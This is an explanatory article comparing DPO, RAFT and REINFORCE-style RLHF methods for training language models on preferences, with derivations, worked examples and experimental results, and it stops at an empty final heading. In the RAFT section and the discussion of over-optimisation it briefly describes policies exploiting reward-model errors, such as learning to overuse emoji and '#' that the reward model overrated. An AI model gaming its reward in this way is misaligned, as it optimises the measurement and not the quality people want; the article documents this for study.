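# DPO and RAFT compared with online REINFORCE-style RLHF

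## What are these methods for, and what does "RL-free" mean?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Reward rAnked FineTuning (RAFT) and REINFORCE-style reinforcement learning are methods for training a language model on human judgements of its answers. All grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI used to make InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes the model on the best-scored of its own answers. REINFORCE-style methods raise or lower the probability of each sampled answer according to its score. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) reported that REINFORCE-style training gave better models than DPO and RAFT, which it grouped together as "RL-free". DPO and RAFT avoid reinforcement learning in different senses, so the interpretation of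 that result depends partly on what "RL-free" means.

### From imitation to preferences

After pretraining, a language model continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar facts. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable by minimising −log π(y|x), where x is the prompt, y is the response and π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to y given x. In reinforcement learning terms, a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is a *policy*.

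After SFT the model can follow instructions, but it has learned only by imitation. The SFT loss carries no information about which answers to avoid or which of two acceptable answers is better. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that good demonstrations also tend to cost more than comparisons. So developers show people two responses to one prompt and ask which is better. This produces a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for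 the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in quality:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

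If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

To estimate the scores, developers train a *reward model*. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a whole response. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the preference pairs, where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. This pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The trained reward model can score any response, including ones no person has read.

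That reach is also a weakness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two approximations in standard RLHF: the reward model must generalise to unfamiliar responses, and the Bradley–Terry model must fit human choices. The fit can fail even when every annotator is consistent. Zeng and colleagues construct a case in which three annotators rank three answers C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The usual form of DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so this flaw gives neither DPO nor online RLHF an advantage.

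### The shared objective

Once the scores exist, the obvious step is to train the policy to produce high-scoring responses. Without any restraint this ends badly. The policy with the highest expected score would give one top-scoring response to each prompt, every time, as Raheja and Pochhi note, and Ahmadian and colleagues warn that the model's text loses coherence. The RLHF objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

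$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of training prompts and π_ref is the *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on divergence.

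An equivalent way to apply the penalty is to deduct β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from each response's reward. With β = 0.1, a response that the policy now gives twenty times as often as the reference model loses about 0.3 points. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point, which leaves more room for real improvement and for exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

REINFORCE-style methods estimate the gradient of this objective from sampled responses and follow it. DPO rearranges the objective's exact solution so that developers can train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. RAFT is less closely tied to the objective. Its loss contains no KL term, so the KL penalty has an effect only if the developer ranks the samples by the KL-adjusted reward instead of the raw reward.

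### What PPO involves

For years the standard way to optimise this objective was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. In each round the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete response. The KL penalty applies at every token (a word or piece of a word). A *value network*, or critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each partial response. PPO compares the actual outcome with that estimate to calculate an advantage for each token, then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a single batch can change the policy.

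A PPO run can therefore need four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Training alternates between the policy and the value network while the other two stay frozen. With billions of parameters in each model, this takes a lot of memory and compute, and Ahmadian and colleagues add that tuning PPO requires specialist knowledge.

The other methods simplify this setup. REINFORCE-style methods drop the value network and compare each reward with a simple average. RAFT also drops the value network, and it replaces the policy gradient with ordinary fine-tuning. The original form of DPO uses no value network or reward model and samples no new responses during training.

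Preference training is now one of several stages. Lambert's outline of current practice also includes SFT and reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. In the latter, a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, so no reward model is needed. Much of the recent evidence on these algorithms comes from this newer setting, where the reward is far harder to dispute.

### Fresh, recent and fixed responses

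Training is *online* when the current policy generates the responses it trains on, and *offline* when the responses come from a fixed dataset. *Semi-online* training uses a recently refreshed copy of the policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe all three with one parameter, s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the copy that generates responses. Training is fully online at s = 1, offline at s = ∞, and semi-online at values such as 5, 10 or 100. They ran the DPO loss across this range. DPO was designed for offline training and is usually used that way, but its loss doesn't require old data.

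The word "offline" covers different kinds of data. In the offline runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the starting model had written the responses before training began, so the data were only out of date. Public preference datasets often contain responses written by other models. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to Lambert. A policy trained on such pairs may learn about responses it would almost never produce.

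The term "online" can also be misleading because it describes the responses, not the human judgements. People cannot compare responses as fast as a training run generates them, so the standard pipeline scores new responses with a frozen reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons.

### Two questions behind one label

Each method discussed here involves a choice of where its responses come from and a choice of how its loss uses them. Raheja and Pochhi's survey similarly treats the source of the data, the preference model and the form of regularisation as separate axes. In practice, particular choices tend to occur together, so comparisons easily mix them up.

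| Method | Source of responses | Loss | Separate reward model | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current policy | Policy gradient with clipping | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE, RLOO | Current policy | Policy gradient | Yes | No |
| RAFT | Current policy | Supervised loss on the best of k samples | Yes | No |
| DPO, original form | Fixed dataset | Classification loss on preference pairs | No | No |
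| Online DPO | Current policy | Classification loss on preference pairs | Usually, to label the pairs | No |

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is the main REINFORCE variant in the 2024 comparison. It samples k responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others.

Ahmadian and colleagues call DPO and RAFT "RL-free" because neither includes the reinforcement-learning stage of the RLHF pipeline. Usage varies. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) applies the term to DPO, in contrast to PPO, RLOO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the mean of its group. For RAFT, the label accurately describes only the loss, because RAFT draws k responses from the current policy and scores them with a reward model, as RLOO does.

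Comparing RAFT with RLOO mostly tests the loss, because both can train on the same kind of fresh, scored samples. Original DPO differs from RLOO in both its data and its loss, and it also drops the reward model. If RLOO beats DPO, we can't tell from that result alone which difference was responsible.

Even when "RL-free" describes only the loss, it overstates the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) starts from the reinforcement-learning objective and removes every response with a negative reward, which leaves supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward. Methods that fine-tune a model on its own filtered outputs follow this pattern. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) considers GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and each response's advantage spread evenly over its tokens. Without the KL penalty and clipping, the update becomes weighted supervised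 learning on good and bad responses. Under those assumptions, RAFT differs mainly in lacking the part of the update that makes bad responses less likely.

DPO has that downward push because its loss contrasts a chosen response with a rejected one. It also still uses a reward in one sense. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's acts as an implicit reward model inside the DPO loss.

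### How researchers measure success

The easiest measure to compute is the average reward on held-out prompts. It shows whether an optimiser increased the reward, but it is affected by every error in the reward model. If testing uses the same reward model as training, the measure also favours RAFT and RLOO over original DPO, which doesn't train on that model's scores.

A *win rate* comes closer to the real goal. It is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a comparison response. The judge can be a person but is often another language model. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, uses 805 instructions and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. It averages the judge's probability of preferring the model under test, as Zeng and colleagues describe.

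Model judges have biases. Lambert mentions GPT-4's length bias and its bias toward text that resembles its own output. AlpacaEval offers a length-controlled score to address the first. The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. Lanchantin and colleagues scored their models on Arena-Hard, another instruction-following benchmark, with two versions of GPT-4. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO under the older judge, GPT-4-1106, but GRPO scored higher under GPT-4o, by 54.3 to 50.4. A gap of a few points under a single judge is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

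The remaining measure is the KL divergence from the reference model, which researchers estimate by sampling responses from the policy and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. Lambert describes it as a budget that training uses up. A policy that has moved further has had more opportunity to raise its reward, so a higher reward at a much higher KL may only mean that one run was longer or had a weaker penalty. Raheja and Pochhi describe the typical pattern of *over-optimisation*, in which the measured reward keeps rising as the KL divergence grows, while true quality peaks and then falls. Moving further may also make a model lose older skills. In experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that Lambert recounts, the KL divergence between the starting and the trained model, measured on the new task, closely tracked how much the model forgot of earlier tasks (R² =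 0.96).

Two runs with the same β can finish at very different distances from the reference model. REINFORCE-style training applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy is currently producing. In DPO, as Raheja and Pochhi explain, the constraint holds only at the loss's ideal solution and does not restrain the policy before it gets there. A fair comparison therefore needs β tuned separately for each method and the resulting KL reported alongside the reward or win rate.

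## How does DPO learn from preference pairs?

DPO starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised RLHF objective. In that solution, the reward for a response determines how far the best policy raises or lowers the response's probability relative to the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation to write the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry model. This gives a loss that developers can minimise on preference pairs, much as they would train a classifier.

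### From the objective to the loss

Take a single prompt x. The policy should maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over its own responses. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β). The policy's probability π(y|x) now stands over π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which is positive but does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing by the sum, Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

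$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*.

The formula reweights the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model has only two responses to a prompt, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and B's reward is one point higher. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of B over A by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises B's probability to 0.45. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and B's probability exceeds 0.999.

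For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. DPO avoids it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the two-response example with β = 0.5, B's log probability ratio is log(0.451/0.1) = 1.51, and A's is log(0.549/0.9) = −0.49. They differ by 2, and multiplying by β recovers the one-point lead.

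Z(x) still appears in the expression for a single reward. The Bradley–Terry model, however, needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β log Z(x). Subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\Big)$$

The optimal policy π\* is still unknown. The last step puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the network's parameters, and adjusts θ to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

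$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\Big)\Big]$$

To compute the DPO loss, the training program runs the policy and the reference model on both the chosen and the rejected response, adds up the token log-probabilities for each response under each model, and puts the four sums into the loss formula.

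### The implicit reward

DPO's *implicit reward* is r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is positive for responses that the policy is more likely to give than the reference model is, and negative for those it is less likely to give. The DPO loss is −log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_c) − r̂_θ(x, y_r)), which is the reward-model loss of ordinary RLHF with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. DPO therefore does fit a reward model, a point Lambert says people often misunderstand. Because the policy and the reward model are the same network, no second stage of optimisation is needed once the reward fits the comparisons.

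Restricting the reward to the form β log(π/π_ref) loses no generality in principle. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same human choices and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of such functions contains exactly one of this form, the one for which Z(x) = 1.

This prompt-level constant can make gradient estimates noisy in policy-gradient methods. PPO's value network and the average in REINFORCE-style methods help reduce that noise. DPO needs neither because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

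### What the derivation assumes

DPO's derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry model, as standard RLHF does. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and standard RLHF have the same ideal solution even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, provided that some finite reward function fits the preferences best.

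The reference model must also give every response a probability above zero, because otherwise the log-ratio is undefined. Language models normally do this, although the probability can be extremely small.

A more demanding assumption is that the network can represent the optimum π\*. The derivation optimises over all possible probability distributions, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response combinations. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses what DPO learns when the network cannot represent π\*. Among the implicit rewards that the network can express, DPO selects the one that best predicts the recorded choices, weighting each pair by its frequency in the data. A different selection of pairs can therefore produce a different policy, even with unlimited data from people whose preferences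 have not changed. RLHF with the same network would instead aim for the highest penalised reward that the network can achieve.

Zeng and colleagues find another gap in the last step of the derivation, which replaces π\* with a freely trainable network. This drops the requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward model, so the DPO loss can have minimisers that RLHF would never produce.

In the original recipe, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model and ask people to compare them. When developers reuse a public dataset instead, the responses usually didn't come from their reference model. To partly correct this mismatch, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference model.

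### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\big(g_c-g_r\big)\Big]$$

Here g_c is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability under the policy, and g_r is the gradient of the rejected response's. Training moves against the gradient of the loss. The bracket on the right directs the update towards a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. With only the first half of the bracket, the update would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response.

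DPO weights each pair's gradient by one minus the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the recorded human choice. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. As the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly by a larger margin, the pair's weight shrinks towards zero and training concentrates on other pairs. If the implicit reward ranks a pair incorrectly, the weight is above 0.5 and approaches 1 as the error grows.

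The weight also keeps the method stable. Without it, the update becomes a version of *unlikelihood training*, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Log-probability has no lower bound, so the update keeps pushing rejected responses down even when they are already very unlikely. When Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training on summarisation, the model produced long runs of the word "when".

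### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen response's log-ratio to the reference model is +2 and the rejected response's is −3. The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5) = 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474, and the weight is 1 − 0.622 = 0.378.

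The table sets this pair beside three other states, all with β = 0.1.

| State of the pair | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Worked example | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Ranked the wrong way round | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| Ranked correctly by a wide margin | +15 | −15 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

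The shifts in the worked example look large for whole responses but are small for each token. In a response of 100 tokens, a log-ratio of +2 means the policy has raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. DPO can therefore produce a large margin through many small changes.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −10 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one would give the same margin, loss and weight as +2 and −3. In the first case, though, the policy would have made the chosen response much less likely, which can happen in practice.

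### What β controls

The DPO loss has no separate KL term. The KL constraint enters only through the reference model, as Liu, Fang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). The coefficient β scales log-ratios into rewards.

Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another, so the odds are 4 to 1. The loss for that pair is lowest when the implicit reward predicts those odds. With β = 0.5, the policy must multiply the reference model's probability ratio between the preferred response and the other by 4² = 16. With β = 0.1, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million. A larger β therefore lets the policy fit the same preferences while staying closer to the reference model.

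β also changes how quickly a pair's influence fades. With β = 0.5, the pair in the worked example would have a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.076, against 0.378 with β = 0.1. The factor β in front of the gradient partly offsets this, but that factor is the same for every pair. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as the RMSprop algorithm that Rafailov and colleagues used, largely cancel it.

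Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as fixed by β, because training moves toward the solution that β defines. This holds only if that solution is at a finite distance, which is often not the case with real datasets. They usually record one judgement per pair, so the observed preference rate is 100% even if the true rate is, say, 80%. No finite gap between the two responses' implicit rewards produces a rate of 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β.

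Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible responses and a dataset in which the first beat both others and the second beat the third. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO moved towards always giving the first response at every penalty strength they tried. This toy problem involved no language model, and stopping early would limit the effect. They add that standard RLHF is partly protected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

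Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target, where τ plays the role of β:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5, so the pair in the worked example would already have zero loss, and widening its gap would increase the loss.

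### The experiments behind the original claim

The claim that DPO matches or beats PPO comes from three experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They usually used β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after other developers had found suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, an open chat model released in October 2023, was the first of many popular models trained with DPO.

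In the controlled sentiment task, the policy, GPT-2-large, had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward and labelled the training pairs. The fine-tuned starting model, which was also the reference model, generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, giving six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total. These data fit DPO's assumptions unusually well because the reference model had generated every response.

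Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could plot it against the KL divergence from the reference model without needing a judge. They made 22 training runs with different penalty strengths, covering DPO, PPO, unlikelihood training and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

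That last result is as much evidence about PPO as about DPO. No method could achieve a better trade-off between reward and KL than a perfect optimiser with access to the true reward, so the PPO runs fell well short of the optimum of their own objective. The researchers had normalised the rewards, tuned the settings and used batches of 1,024, so the baseline was not careless. The experiment cannot show whether the remaining shortfall came from PPO itself or from this implementation.

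The summarisation task used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and learned from existing human comparisons of summaries written by a similar model. GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At high temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the base model, while DPO's declined much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

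The researchers also tested both models on CNN and Daily Mail news articles without further training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%, again at temperature zero.

A direct comparison of the two methods on the Reddit posts shows how much the four-point gap depends on the judge. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when told that the summary should be concise, but only 47% of the time without that instruction. Without it, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people liked, so the researchers used the prompt that asked for concision for their main results. The human judgements support this choice, but the sample is small and most items had two judges, so the 58% result only narrowly rules out an even split.

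The last experiment tested dialogue, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a chosen and a rejected response from an unidentified large model. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, first fine-tuned on the chosen responses. GPT-4 compared each method's response with the dataset's chosen one. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses, and it did about as well as or better than best-of-N sampling with 128 samples per prompt.

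GPT-4's verdicts in this test were sometimes clearly wrong. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's response was "11", which GPT-4 judged accurate.

The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They then used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, reasoning that both optimise the same reward. Summarisation was therefore the only test of DPO against a working PPO model on human preference data, and DPO's lead was modest. None of the experiments included REINFORCE or repeated fine-tuning on the best samples.

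Later work suggests that PPO had room to improve. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why PPO did poorly in academic benchmarks while companies used it successfully. They traced much of the difference to three implementation choices: normalising the advantages, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all of their tests.

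## How does RAFT learn from its own best samples?

RAFT needs a reward model and a policy that already gives some good answers. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a compromise between PPO, which they considered unstable and memory-intensive, and fine-tuning on a fixed set of good answers. A fixed set works well only if it covers the answers the best policy would give, and there are far too many possible texts to ensure that. RAFT instead keeps generating new training data from the policy as it improves.

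### The loop

Each round has three steps:

1. Take a batch of b prompts and sample k responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score every response with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the kept responses with the SFT loss.

The next round starts from the fine-tuned policy, and the loop ends when the reward levels off. Dong and colleagues used batches of 2,048 prompts. With k = 32, the policy generates 65,536 responses in each round and is trained twice on 2,048 of them. The policy changes during those passes while the samples stay the same, so this version of RAFT is, strictly speaking, semi-online.

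RAFT uses only the order of the scores. If four responses score 0.2, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.4, RAFT trains on the second and discards the rest. It would do the same if the scores were ten times as large, or if the second response led by only 0.01. Badly scaled rewards, which can destabilise PPO, therefore don't affect RAFT. But RAFT also trains on the best of the four responses even when all four are bad.

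RAFT ranks responses within each prompt because Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero point across prompts. Dong and colleagues also describe a global version, which samples one response per prompt and keeps the top 1/k of the whole batch. It needs fewer samples but would favour prompts that happen to receive high scores.

Generation, scoring and fine-tuning are separate steps, so RAFT can load one model at a time, whereas PPO needs four loaded at once. Developers can also inspect the kept responses before training on them. In an early run, the reward model gave overly high scores to responses containing emoji and the "#" sign, and the policy soon began using both often. The researchers noticed a sudden drop in the diversity of the kept responses, then cleaned or deleted those containing the symbols.

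### What the policy imitates

Best-of-N sampling, which served as a baseline for DPO, is itself a policy and is also called *best-of-k*. It gives good answers but is slow, because every answer requires k generations and k calls to the reward model. RAFT trains the language model to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that best-of-k selects from k attempts.

To see what this does to the probabilities, let F(y) be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that score below y. Response y comes out on top if one of the k draws is y and the other k − 1 all score lower. Ignoring ties, this gives:

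$$\pi_{k}(y|x) = k\,F(y)^{k-1}\,\pi(y|x)$$

With k = 8, a response that beats 90% of the others becomes 3.8 times as likely, while a middling response becomes one-sixteenth as likely. No response can become more than eight times as likely in one round.

This formula has the same form as the optimal policy that DPO starts from, which multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β). Since F^(k−1) equals exp((k−1) log F), best-of-k is the exact solution of a KL-penalised objective in which the reward is log F and β is 1/(k−1). *BOND* (2024) derives this result for language models, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) extends it to other rules for accepting samples. The selection step therefore limits how far the target can move in a single round, even without a KL penalty.

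A widely used formula gives the KL divergence between best-of-k and the original policy as log k − (k−1)/k, which is 1.2 for k = 8 and 2.5 for k = 32. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be much lower. For example, if a policy has only two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large k is.

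The limit applies to each round separately, and the effects of successive rounds compound. The best of eight draws from a best-of-eight policy is the best of 64 draws from the original policy, so t rounds of perfect imitation would amount to best-of-kᵗ. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a similar loop in which higher-scoring samples are more likely, but not certain, to be picked. They prove that the model's expected reward rises to the maximum available, the variance of the reward shrinks to zero, and the model loses diversity. When k is very large, t rounds of their loop are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t, so running more rounds has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, and stopping early keeps the model closer to the original. Mixing some of the original data into every round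 also keeps the model from drifting without limit.

Real fine-tuning falls well short of perfect imitation. In one run by Dong and colleagues with k = 8, the starting model's best-of-8 responses, the first training target, had an average reward of 2.48, but the policy levelled off at 2.14 after 15 to 18 rounds. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) still reports some loss of diversity early in RAFT runs on mathematics.

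### Choosing k and the temperature

A larger k gives the policy a better target, but each extra sample helps less than the one before, because it has to beat a best response that is already good. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the average reward of best-of-k satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{i\le k} r(x,y_i)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log k}$$

Going from 8 samples to 32 raises the last term by 29%, and raising it by another 41% would take 1,024 samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same rate differently. When the rewards have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the gain in average reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-k grows no faster than log k. Dong and colleagues cite this slow growth as their reason for running many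 rounds with a moderate k.

The bound describes the target for one round, and the final models need not follow the same curve. With the sampling temperature at 0.85, the results were:

| k | Final mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.180 | 3.953 |
| 16 | 2.251 | 3.953 |
| 32 | 2.329 | 3.953 |

Each doubling of k added 0.07 to 0.08, so the gain per doubling had not visibly shrunk by k = 32, but each doubling also required twice as many responses per round.

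Temperature controls how varied the k responses are. A higher temperature gives the policy more chance of writing something unusually good, but it makes the typical response worse. With k = 8, the second effect was stronger. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 cut the starting model's best-of-8 reward from 3.41 to 2.48. The final model's reward fell only from 2.198 to 2.143, and its text was more varied. Increasing k to 32 at temperature 1.0 brought the starting model's best-of-32 reward to 3.43 and the final model's reward to 2.294. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend the highest temperature at which the text stays sensible, combined with a larger k.

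The best temperature also changes during training. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, compares the highest reward among up to 100 samples at different temperatures. For a model that had already been through RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. Meta's researchers concluded that developers with a limited budget need to readjust the temperature throughout training.

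### Adding a KL penalty to the ranking

Developers who want to explicitly limit drift from the reference model can rank samples by the KL-adjusted reward, which is the reward minus β times the response's log-ratio. Suppose response A scores 2.0 and has a log-ratio of 8, while response B scores 1.7 and has a log-ratio of 3. With β = 0.1, their adjusted rewards are 1.2 and 1.4, so RAFT keeps B. This requires running both the policy and the reference model on every sample. The scale of the reward also matters again, because the penalty is subtracted from it.

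The penalty affects only which response RAFT keeps. Fine-tuning then raises that response's probability, even if the policy already produces it far more often than the reference model does. In the original experiments, raising the penalty's weight β from 0 to 0.1 kept the policy closer to the starting model and lowered the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029.

### The 2023 experiment

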